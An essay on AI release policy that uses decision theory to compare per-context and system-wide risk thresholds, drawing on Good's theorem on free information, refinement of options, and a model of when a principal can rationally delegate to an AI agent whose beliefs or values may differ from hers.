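# Whether AI release thresholds should be set per context or for the whole system

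## Release decisions, thresholds and contexts

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use a trained AI system, for what purposes and in what form. The developer has four broad options. It can withhold the system. It can release it only to some users, such as vetted researchers or a small group of beta testers, or only for some uses. It can release it to everyone as a hosted service, which runs on the developer's computers and receives users' requests through a website or an application programming interface (API). Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a copy.

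*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that there are options between fully closed and fully open release, and a developer can widen access in stages while it watches for unexpected uses. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2. The Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Even after publication, not everyone can run the weights in practice, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the choice of release channel matters so much for open models because a developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall published weights. Withholding a system rarely means that nobody uses it. Ziosi,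 Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, under rules about which outsiders know little.

### Risk, expected harm and net benefit

Any use of a system carries some risk, and someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines it more broadly as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes the chance of an unexpected gain. The narrower definition suits release decisions better because it keeps harm and benefit separate until someone weighs them against each other.

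Multiplying the probability *p* of a harm by its severity *h* gives the expected harm. Where several harms are possible, the products add up:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Net benefit is expected benefit minus expected harm, measured in the same units. Suppose that over one year a system's users can expect to gain $5 million from it, and that the system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an incident that costs $200 million. The expected harm is 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million, so the net benefit is $3 million.

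Expected harm doesn't reflect many people's stronger aversion to very large losses. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $20 billion loss also has an expected cost of $2 million, yet many people would accept the smaller loss at the higher probability and refuse this one. Regulators in older industries therefore often set their limits as several pairs of probability and severity, but they disagree widely about the level. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year.

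An assessor also needs a baseline, because criminals broke into networks before they had AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore estimate the additional harm from AI. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attempt causes. They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference.

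### Limits on risk, on capability and on net benefit

A release threshold is a level of estimated risk above which a system may not be released, or may be released only with further safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that a threshold is meaningful only if a decision follows when an estimate crosses it.

A risk threshold states the limit in terms of probability and severity. US aviation rules, one of the examples that Koessler and colleagues give, allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold instead states what a model can do, for instance whether it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It serves as a proxy for risk, and an imperfect one, since the danger also depends on how many people want such help and how well prepared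 society is. (The computing power that went into training is a cruder proxy still, which regulators use to pick out models for closer study.)

The remaining form is a threshold for net benefit, under which a system may be released if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, perhaps by some margin. Maritime regulators have developed a similar target for how much benefit to society must offset the risk of one death. They derived the figure from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this approach would transfer well to AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as advances in basic science.

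The three forms can produce different results for the same system. The system with a 1 in 100 chance of a $200 million incident passes a net-benefit test by $3 million but fails a risk threshold that allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of any loss above $100 million. Whether it passes a capability threshold depends on a test of its skills, and the result would be the same whether ten people or ten million used it.

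A rule can also combine a cap on risk with a weighing of risks against benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which the company stops development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot mitigate, and weighs risks against benefits below that level. A cap prohibits risk above a fixed level whatever the benefit, but benefit can still affect where that level is set, since a regulator may choose to tolerate more risk from an activity that does more good.

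### Whether risk estimates can decide a release

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that risk thresholds are right in principle. Such thresholds refer directly to harm to society, allow cyberattacks and biological attacks to be measured in the same unit, and, when fixed in advance, make it harder for a company to argue afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But the researchers considered risk estimates much more uncertain than capability tests, because past incidents supply little data, rare and extreme events are hard to estimate in any field, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which know about attackers. They therefore advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. An estimate of risk could inform a release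 decision but should not determine it.

That advice still mostly holds in 2026. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts and call the field nascent. They find no consensus on the state of the art, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to use it. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, still express acceptable risk mostly through capability thresholds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes capability evaluation as the dominant method of analysing risk.

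Anterola and colleagues estimated that cyberattacks would cause about $68 billion in additional harm each year if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a public API. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. They compare their estimate with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from a Californian law on catastrophic risk. The law refers to a single incident, so the comparison is only one of magnitude.

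The calculation has weak inputs. All of its results depend on an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues assumed many of the other values, and they did not count AI's benefits to defenders. Public access still exceeds the reference level across the full range of damage estimates. The result for access limited to vetted customers is much less certain. It falls below the reference level under the central assumptions, but it depends on how well identity checks, monitoring and safeguards work, for which they had no measured values. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure.

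These results suggest that a risk estimate can support a decision when the margin is tenfold or more, but not when it is narrow. Anterola and colleagues, however, offer their estimate as an aid to setting capability thresholds, not as a rule for release. The narrow margin was in the case about restricted access. This is awkward for any scheme of separate thresholds, because deciding to release a system to some users and not to others requires that kind of estimate.

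### Contexts, partitions and two ways of dividing risk

A context is a class of uses that a release decision can treat separately. It can be defined by task, user, tools or place, such as drafting letters in an office or testing a bank's network with the bank's permission. The same model can pose very different risks in different contexts. Jackson and colleagues regard capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves, because harm also depends on how attackers behave and how vulnerable their targets are. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to in Seoul in May 2024, allow a company to define thresholds by deployment context as well as by capability or estimated risk (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

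A partition divides the possibilities into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. If every use of a system falls into exactly one context, the contexts form a partition, and their expected harms add up to the expected harm of the whole system. Splitting a context, for example office drafting into drafting with and without a human check, produces a refinement of that partition.

Many lists of risks do not meet this definition. Raman and colleagues use eight categories, including cyberattacks and model autonomy, and acknowledge that the categories overlap, because an attacker could use a highly autonomous model to carry out a cyberattack. Adding up the harm in such categories would count some of it twice.

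Most published work divides AI risks by type of harm, which is easy to confuse with dividing them by context of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 domains of risk. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, on present trends, at 10% or more in 18 of those domains. Developers also usually set separate thresholds for biological risks, cyber risks and loss of control over AI systems.

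Setting thresholds by context instead divides the same harm according to who is using the system and for what. Capability thresholds specify what developers must do as models improve but leave largely open who may obtain the capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access to fill this gap.

The two divisions can describe a single system at once. Suppose that the $2 million of expected harm in the earlier example breaks down like this:

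| Expected harm per year | Office work | Security testing | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | $0.2m | $1.4m | $1.6m |
| Biological harm | $0.3m | $0.1m | $0.4m |
| All harms | $0.5m | $1.5m | $2.0m |

The right-hand column divides the total by harm, and the bottom row divides it by context. An assessor who sees only the column knows that cyberattack is the larger problem and may ask for better filters against malicious code. She cannot see that seven-eighths of the cyberattack figure comes from security testing, so she has no reason to restrict that use while leaving office work unrestricted. If she saw only the bottom row, she could block security testing, but she would not know which safeguard might make it safe to allow again.

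### The level of the estimate and the level of the decision

Choosing between context-specific and system-wide thresholds involves two separate choices. The first is whether to estimate risk for each context or for the whole system, and the second is whether to make a release decision for each context or for the whole system. An aggregate threshold limits the combined risk of all contexts, while a context-specific threshold limits the estimated risk of one context and governs release in that context only.

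An assessor can estimate harm separately for each context even when the release decision covers the whole system. Suppose the threshold for total harm is $2.4 million a year. The assessor estimates $0.5 million for office work and $1.5 million for security testing. The total is $2 million, so the system passes and is released for both uses. Her separate estimates are still useful because the total depends on the usage mix, the share of use that falls in each context. If use for security testing grows by half and its harm grows in proportion, the total rises to $2.75 million and the system no longer passes. If she had made only one estimate for the whole system, she would have had to redo it to find this out.

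If the rule instead sets a context-specific threshold of $1 million for each use, the same two estimates permit release for office work but not for security testing.

US regulators of rocket launches have moved from separate risk limits to a combined one, though they divided the limits by hazard, not by use. According to Koessler and colleagues, they used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined, which is slightly more than the old limits added together.

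A single estimate of harm can also be used for several release decisions. In its simplest form, the method of Anterola and colleagues multiplies one estimate of the harm under public access by a factor for each form of release. The factor is 1 for a public API and lower for gated access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that restricting access reduces every kind of harm in the same proportion.

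A rule can also set limits at both levels. The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to have an acceptable residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards), both for each hazard and overall. According to Ziosi and colleagues' reading of their safety frameworks, frontier developers mostly assess one type of risk at a time and often give no criteria for combining those assessments into a judgement about the whole system. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

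## When dividing the outcomes changes the best choice

According to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, estimating harm separately for each context does not by itself make a system more or less worth releasing. But the best choice can change when a developer can act differently in different contexts.

### A fixed option has the same value on every partition

Decision theorists put gains and losses of every kind on a single scale, which they call utility. In the examples below, utility is net benefit. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

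In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of the theory that suits questions about partitions. It treats options, states of the world and outcomes all as propositions, statements that can be true or false, and gives each of them a probability and a utility. Let R be the proposition that a developer releases a system, and let S₁ to Sₙ be any partition. The expected utility of release is then

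EU(R) = U(R and S₁) × P(S₁ given R) + … + U(R and Sₙ) × P(Sₙ given R)

where P(S₁ given R) is the probability of S₁ if the developer releases the system. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives this formula for any partition whatever, so the result cannot depend on how finely an assessor divides the possibilities.

Consider a system with two contexts. Context A accounts for 90% of use and context B for 10%. An average use brings a benefit of 10 in either context, but its expected harm is 2 in A and 90 in B. (The units are arbitrary.) The net benefit per use is therefore 8 in A and −80 in B, and the expected utility of releasing the system for every use is

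EU(R) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−80) = 7.2 − 8 = −0.8

An assessor who does not divide the uses at all reaches the same figure. The average benefit is 10, the average harm is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 90 = 10.8, and the difference is −0.8. Further partitions give it again:

| Partition | Share of use and net benefit per use in each class | Value of releasing everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | All uses: 100%, −0.8 | −0.8 |
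| By context | A: 90%, 8. B: 10%, −80 | −0.8 |
| By context, with A split | A with a human check: 60%, 9. A without: 30%, 6. B: 10%, −80 | −0.8 |
| By customer | Businesses: 50%, 4.48. Private users: 50%, −6.08 | −0.8 |

(The last row assumes that 4% of business use and 16% of private use fall in context B.)

The results have to agree because the value of each class is already an average over everything in it. For example, two-thirds of the use in context A has a human check, so A's value of 8 is the weighted average of 9 with a check and 6 without. Splitting A replaces the 8 with the 9 and the 6, and the formula then averages them back to 8.

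The formula weights each class by its probability given release, which matters when the usage mix depends on how the developer releases the system. Leonard Savage's older theory, published in 1954, weights each state by its probability regardless of what the agent does. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, illustrates it with someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Leaving her umbrella at home has a utility of −10 if it rains, carrying it has a utility of −1 if it stays dry, and the other outcomes have a utility of 0. Carrying the umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, so she can use 30% for both options. She should take it, because its expected utility is −0.7, compared with −3 for leaving it at home.

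The form of release can affect the chance of an attack. Suppose a hosted service is worth 10 if no serious attack follows and −90 if one does, and publishing the weights is worth 2 more in either case. If the chance of an attack is 5% for both, publishing is better, with an expected value of 7 against 5. But if publishing raises the chance to 15%, its expected value falls to −3. An assessor who used one probability for both options would then choose wrongly, because they would have divided the possibilities into "attack" and "no attack" as if the choice didn't affect which one happens. Some later decision theories also depend on how the possibilities are divided, or partitioned. According to *Decision theory and partition dependence*, a question on an online forum, the causal theories of David Lewis and Jordan Howard Sobel require a suitable partition, while James Joyce's does not.

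### Choosing separately in each context

So far the developer has considered only releasing the system for every use. If it must make a single decision for both contexts, it withholds the system, because releasing it yields −0.8 and withholding it yields 0. Knowing exactly how much harm each context causes does not help, because the developer cannot act on the difference.

If the developer can decide separately, it releases the system in context A and refuses it in context B:

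| | Context A | Context B | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Benefit per use | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harm per use | 2 | 90 | 10.8 |
| Contribution if released | 7.2 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Best choice | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Value of best choice | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |

Separate decisions earn 7.2 and a single decision earns nothing.

Now suppose the expected harm in context B is 5 instead of 90. Average harm for the whole system is then 2.3, so the best single decision is to release it everywhere, which earns 7.7. Deciding separately for each context also leads to release in both and earns the same 7.7. Context B is still more than twice as harmful as context A, but the difference doesn't change the best choice.

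When the harm in context B is 60, release is still the best single decision, because the 7.2 gained in A outweighs the 5 lost in B, leaving a net benefit of 2.2. Deciding separately keeps the 7.2 and avoids the loss, so the result is 5 higher. Where the only options are to release or withhold, the gain from deciding separately always equals the smaller of the net benefit in the contexts where release is worthwhile and the net loss in the others. A developer making a single decision has to accept either the loss or the forgone benefit, and picks whichever is smaller, while separate decisions avoid both. The gain therefore stops growing once the harm in B passes 82, when the best single decision switches from release to withholding, and it is still 7.2 at a harm of 9,000.

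The general rule covers any number of contexts and options. If wᵢ is the share of use in context i and U(a, i) is the value of option a there, then

Σᵢ wᵢ × maxₐ U(a, i) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ × U(a, i)

The left side is the average value when each context uses its own best option, and the right side is the average value when every context uses the single option that is best overall. The left side cannot be smaller, because each context's best option does at least as well there as the overall choice. It is larger only if some other option beats the overall choice in at least one context.

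Separate decisions have less of an advantage when the developer has more options for the whole system. Suppose the developer could require human approval of every request. This would lower the benefit per use from 10 to 9 in both contexts and the expected harm in B from 90 to 6, but leave the harm in A unchanged. The net benefit would be 6.6 if approval were required everywhere and 7.5 if it were required only in B. Separate decisions would still be better, but by 0.9 instead of 7.2, so the case for dividing a release decision depends partly on how good the available safeguards are.

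### Good's theorem on free information

The same inequality underlies a theorem about information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells the puzzle. Someone who bets on a horse would rather rely on everything she knows about the race than on the choice of jockey alone. But under the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, the probabilities based on each set of evidence are equally correct. Good replied that an agent who gathers free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who ignores it.

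His proof compares two plans. An agent who chooses now takes the option with the highest expected utility. An agent who first makes a free observation will take whichever option is best in the light of what she finds. She does not yet know what she will find, but she can identify the best option for each possible finding, multiply its expected utility by the probability of that finding, and add up the results. Write g(k, j) for the probability of finding k multiplied by the expected utility of option j given that finding. Then

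value of choosing now = maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

value of observing first = Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j)

Skyrms points out that the formulas differ only in the order of adding and maximising. The sum of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, and it is larger unless one option is best after every finding.

In the two-context example, the developer observes which context a request falls in. Without this observation, it must treat every request alike, and it refuses them all. With it, there is a 90% chance that the request comes from context A and is worth 8, and a 10% chance that it comes from context B and is refused. The plan to observe first is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, the same as before. A context-specific rule is in effect a plan to make this observation before each decision.

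Good's theorem also covers research into the harm itself. Suppose the expected harm of 90 in context B is the average of two equally likely values, 5 and 175, and a free study would show which is correct.

| | No study | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| One decision for the whole system | 0 | 3.85 |
| Separate decisions | 7.2 | 7.45 |

With a single decision, the developer releases everything if the study finds a harm of 5 and withholds everything if it finds 175, so the study is worth half of 7.7, or 3.85. With separate decisions, the developer releases the system in context A whatever the study finds, so the study affects only the decision in B and is worth 0.25. A developer that can withhold the system from a dangerous context has less need to know exactly how dangerous that context is.

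Others proved versions of the result before Good. Frank Ramsey reached one in the 1920s, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Savage proved another in 1954. Torsell points to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hers is perhaps the closest to a release rule, since she considers a series of separate bets and shows that the sum of their expected gains is at least as large for a bettor with more information. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's theorem to evidence that only makes a claim more or less probable. This extension matters for release because a developer can often say only that a request probably comes from a certain context.

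Skyrms shows that the theorem fails under Jeffrey's original decision rule, which judges an act by what it would indicate about the world as well as by what it would cause. His example is a variation on Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000, and a fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if the prediction was that the agent would take it alone. Jeffrey's rule recommends taking only the opaque box. If the agent may look inside first, however, she will take both whatever she sees, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. She would therefore decline a free look. Under a causal rule, which considers only what an act brings about, she would accept. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as a framework that people can combine with different decision rules,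 so using its partitions does not commit anyone to declining free evidence. The two rules should agree for most release decisions, since the harm at issue is harm that the release would cause.

### Refining one's own options and values

Good's agent knows her options and how much she values their results. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) consider agents who are unsure of both. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over it. At first each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting for all of it. After some thought, they realise that the orange can be divided in different ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so giving the seeds to one and the rind to the other is better for both than the vague compromise they started with.

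London and Mohseni work in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, where an option is a proposition and the agent can divide it like any other. She refines an option X by replacing it in her list of options with two narrower ones that do not overlap and together cover every way of doing X. She can reach any finer division by repeating this step. Before she refines X, she does not know the values u₁ and u₂ that she will give the two versions, or the probability q that doing X would have meant doing the first. But she has beliefs about what these might be, and London and Mohseni place two conditions on those beliefs.

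The Refinement Reflection Principle requires her present valuation of X to equal the average she expects after refinement:

U₀(X) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

where E stands for the expected value. The valuation may go up or down when she looks more closely, but she cannot expect in advance that it will go up. If she did, she should value X more highly already. Refinement uncertainty is the condition that she gives some positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being different. In other words, she thinks that the distinction might matter.

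The paper's main result is Theorem 11 in one version of the text and Theorem 4 in another. If X is currently one of the agent's best options and both conditions hold, then the expected value of her best option after refining X is strictly higher than the value of her best option now. The proof is short:

1. Whatever she finds, the larger of u₁ and u₂ is at least as great as their weighted average, and it is greater whenever the two differ and neither version has zero probability.
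2. By refinement uncertainty they may differ, so the expected value of the larger one exceeds the expected value of the average.
3. By the Refinement Reflection Principle, the expected value of the average is U₀(X), which is the value of her best option now.
4. After refining, she can choose the better version, so her best option is worth at least the larger of u₁ and u₂.

For example, suppose X is worth 4 and its two versions are equally probable. The agent sees an even chance that she will value the versions at 9 and 3 or at 3 and 1. The averages are 6 and 2, so the expected average is 4, as the principle requires. The better version is worth 9 in one case and 3 in the other, or 6 on average, so the agent can expect to gain 2 by refining X before she acts.

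Both this theorem and Good's depend on the gap between a maximum and an average, but they concern different kinds of ignorance. Good's agent can list the possible findings of her experiment and knows how she would value each option after any of them, whereas London and Mohseni's agent may not yet have thought of the distinction that will matter.

### From one agent's options to a release decision

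The theorem concerns an agent who examines her own options and values, and applying it to a developer that divides a system's uses into contexts takes some work. The developer can serve both context A and context B, so the alternatives are whole policies, namely release for A only, for B only, or for both. With ten contexts there would be 1,023 such policies. If "release" already means release for every use, release for A only is a new option rather than a narrower version of the old one. London and Mohseni allow for new options by including a catch-all for everything the agent has not yet considered, which she can then refine.

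Theorem 11 also requires X to be one of the best options at present. In the two-context example, release, at −0.8, is worse than withholding the system, so the theorem does not apply to refining release. Refining an option that is not currently the best cannot lower the expected value of the final choice, but it raises that value only if some version might turn out better than the current best. Release for A only meets this condition, and the gain of 7.2 follows from the rule about averages and maxima.

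The theorem is most useful earlier, when a developer is inclined to release a system but has not worked out what forms the release could take. It gives the developer a reason to look for distinctions before knowing what they will reveal. That reason depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

The developer must be able to choose the refined options separately. In the proof, the step from the average to the larger value assumes that the agent can take the better version and leave the other. London and Mohseni note that an agent may draw ever finer distinctions about the world while still having limited control over her own acts. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights may know that context B is dangerous, but it cannot refuse anyone there, so its choice is still between −0.8 and 0. Providers of hosted services have more control, though some users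 will get around any restriction.

The rule about averages also assumes that a decision in one context doesn't affect the others. Suppose running the service at all has a fixed cost of 7.5, which the earlier figures left out. Releasing only in context A would then produce a net loss of 0.3, even though each use in A brings a net benefit of 8. The developer would have to compare whole policies instead of judging each context separately.

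The refined valuations must also be trustworthy. Skyrms describes a related condition for changes of belief. If an agent supposes that her later probability for a claim will be 30%, she should now regard 30% as the right probability for it. Ulysses did not meet this condition before he sailed past the sirens, because he expected their song to convince him that the rocks were safe. He was right to have himself tied to the mast rather than treat the song as free information. Skyrms adds that a method of deliberation designed to produce good news also fails the condition.

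A company that profits from release has an incentive to design its assessments this way. It can keep redrawing its contexts until most of them pass. The Refinement Reflection Principle suggests a check on this, because separate estimates should on average recombine to the earlier estimate for the whole. If a company first puts a system's average harm at 10.8, and its estimates by context then add up to 6, the closer study may have correctly found less harm than expected. If this happens with one system after another, the studies are probably biased. Passing the check would not show that the estimates were accurate, because estimates for small contexts have large errors even when nobody is biased. The theorem also guarantees a gain only as judged by the agent's own beliefs and values, so a developer that ignores harm to outsiders can refine its options faithfully and still release a system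 that it should have withheld.

Both theorems also assume that the agent has definite probabilities and utilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem fails for agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, at least under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. The argument depends partly on how an agent should handle a sequence of decisions, which is disputed. This matters for AI release because risk estimates are often wide ranges, such as the tenfold range for the yearly damage from cybercrime, and an assessor may have no good reason to prefer any one figure in the range.

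Refining must also be free, or its benefit must outweigh the resources it takes. London and Mohseni prove a further theorem about when to stop if each refinement takes resources. Delay can also do harm, even when information is free. Skyrms imagines an agent who always has more free information available and can always put off her decision. If her policy were to accept all free information, she would never act. A developer could likewise keep subdividing contexts while a useful system stays unreleased.

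Gathering free information must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is. A trial release can fail in the same way. If a developer publishes a model's weights for a month to see how people use them in context B, it learns something about B but can no longer close B.

### When other people respond to the information

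Even free and accurate information can do harm when other people act on it. London and Mohseni cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that others' responses to the gathering of information can leave people worse off. Good's theorem assumes that the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. In a game, those states include the other players' actions, which may change once those players know more.

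Suppose a system has two contexts, each of which brings a benefit of 6. One has a serious weakness, but nobody knows which. Attackers can target one open context, and they cause a harm of 20 if they hit the weak one and none otherwise. While they have to guess, the expected harm of opening both contexts is 10, so the developer's net benefit is 12 − 10 = 2. A free public study then identifies the weak context, and all the attackers target it.

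| | No study | Secret study | Public study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision for the whole system | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate decisions | 2 | 6 | 6 |

If the developer can make only one decision, opening both contexts would now earn 12 − 20 = −8, so it withholds the system and earns 0. The study was free and its finding was correct, but it left the developer worse off by 2. The developer avoids this loss if it keeps the study secret, or if it can close the weak context and keep the 6 from the other. In this example, the harm comes from telling attackers where the weakness is when the developer can't close that context alone.

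London and Mohseni argue that refining one's options can help even in games of pure conflict, where whatever one player gains the other loses. They prove that, under certain conditions, refinement by one player raises the players' expected total payoff if they reach the equilibrium with the highest total. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Refinement can uncover a version of an option that both prefer, as it did with the orange. The players must share the same beliefs about what refinement may reveal, and they must think it possible that their interests are not wholly opposed. London and Mohseni accept that the result does not hold for artificial contests such as chess, where the rules guarantee that the players' interests are wholly opposed.

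This offers little reassurance to a developer that faces attackers, because the theorem's total includes the attackers' payoff, which a regulator would not want to increase. A refinement that reveals an easier target may benefit only the attackers.

The theory fits negotiation better. London and Mohseni also prove that when two parties bargain over a single resource, both gain in expectation if they may discover that it has separate parts they value differently. In the most favourable case, where each party wants only what the other does not, both payoffs double. A developer and a regulator might be in a similar position if the developer earns most of its revenue in context A and the regulator is mainly concerned about context B. They could agree to open A and close B if they bargained over each context, whereas bargaining over the whole system would let them settle only how widely to release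 it. However, the regulator would have reason to accept this agreement only if the developer could keep B closed.

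## Trusting a system with every task or only with some

The examples so far treated a system's harm and benefit in each context as fixed figures. When a system makes choices for its users, such as which supplier to pay or which treatment to recommend, those figures depend on how well it chooses. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it is rational to let an AI system decide on a person's behalf, which it calls delegation. The person is the principal and the system is the agent.

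People already delegate to others whose aims differ from their own. An investor may hire an adviser whose fees she would rather not pay, because the adviser knows more than she does. Herrmann and colleagues therefore ask how much misalignment a principal should accept. The answer depends on three properties of the agent. Accuracy is how well its beliefs match the facts. Value alignment is how closely its aims match the principal's. Reach is the set of decision problems and options available to it. A model that can make payments from a company's bank account has a wider reach than the same model in a chat window. The principal is usually unsure about all three properties.

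### Trusting an agent with any problem

In the simplest case, the agent and the principal share the same values and face the same problems, and differ only in their beliefs. A decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff in every state of the world. The principal "values" the agent if, for every decision problem, she expects to do at least as well by letting it choose as by choosing herself.

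In one small example, the principal considers two states, a and b, equally likely. The agent will be 80% confident of a if a is true and 90% confident of b if b is true. One option pays 1 in a and −1 in b, and the other does the reverse, so the principal expects 0 from either option. The agent would pick the winning option in both states, so delegating is worth 1.

Theorem 3.2, which Herrmann and colleagues take from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, states that the principal values the agent if and only if she totally trusts it. Total trust is the condition that

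E(X | A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every uncertain quantity X and every number t, where E is the principal's estimate and A(X) is the agent's estimate of X. If she learned only that the agent's estimate was at least t, her own estimate would have to be at least t too.

One half of the proof shows why delegation fails without total trust. If the condition for total trust fails for some X and t, consider a choice between X and a fixed payment slightly below t. The agent takes X whenever its estimate is at least t, but in those cases the principal expects X to be worth less than the payment, so she would do better to take the payment herself.

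Total trust has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. Dorst and colleagues describe a case where the principal trusts all the agent's probabilities, including its conditional ones, and still should not delegate. A gamble gains 29 in one state, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third. The principal gives these states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so she expects to lose 0.26. The agent's probabilities vary with the true state, but it expects a gain in all three, so it would always accept. Similarly, someone may trust a system's judgement of how likely each kind of accident is and still have reason not to let it weigh small accidents against large ones.

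### When the agent's values may differ

Theorem 3.4 covers a principal who is unsure of the agent's values as well as its beliefs. Write D for the agent's dispositions, meaning the beliefs and values that determine its choices, and u for the principal's utility. If she values the agent across the whole set of problems, then for any two acts a and b,

E(u(a) | D) > E(u(b) | D) implies that an agent with dispositions D also strictly prefers a to b.

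In other words, once she learned what drives the agent, it would have to share all her strict preferences. It could also never consider one event more likely than another if she thought the reverse. Herrmann and colleagues call this near-perfect alignment.

The proof shows that a single disagreement is enough to rule out universal delegation. Suppose the principal would prefer a to b if she knew the agent had dispositions D, but an agent with those dispositions would choose b. The proof then constructs two new acts. The first does a if the agent has dispositions D, the second does b in that case, and both have the same fixed result otherwise. The agent chooses the second. Since the two acts differ only where the principal disagrees with the agent, delegating this choice is worse for her than choosing herself, however unlikely D is.

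This construction requires that, for any two acts and any event, the set of acts also contain one that matches the first if the event occurs and the second if it does not. Few real contexts offer such a wide range of acts. A system that sorts invoices, for example, is unlikely ever to face a choice whose payoffs depend on its own hidden aims. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that it might choose either of two acts it likes equally.

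### How a narrower set of problems relaxes the demand

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The principal does not yet know the bet's price, and she thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent's probability will turn out to be either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if its probability is 60% and certainly will not if it is 40%.

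| Price of the bet | Expected gain if the principal decides | Expected gain if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 |

The principal never does worse by delegating, and she does better when the price is between 40 and 60 cents. The two can still disagree about a bet. If the price were 90 cents and she learned that the agent's probability was 60%, she would want to accept while the agent would refuse. This does not count against delegating, because she would also have refused without knowing the agent's probability.

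The result would change if the agent were also offered a bet on rain that costs 90 cents but is void if the agent's probability of rain is 40%. The principal would accept this bet. There is an even chance that it stands and she makes 10 cents, so she expects to gain 5 cents. The agent would refuse it. So although she can trust the agent with every simple bet on rain, she can't trust it with a set that also includes this one.

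Dorst and colleagues describe limited trust of this kind in relation to a question, meaning a partition of the possibilities. To value an expert on a question is to prefer the expert's choice in every decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer. They show that valuing an expert in this way implies total trust on that question, but they only conjecture the converse. Their paper therefore establishes only one direction of the equivalence for a single context, although Theorem 3.2 establishes both directions for all problems together.

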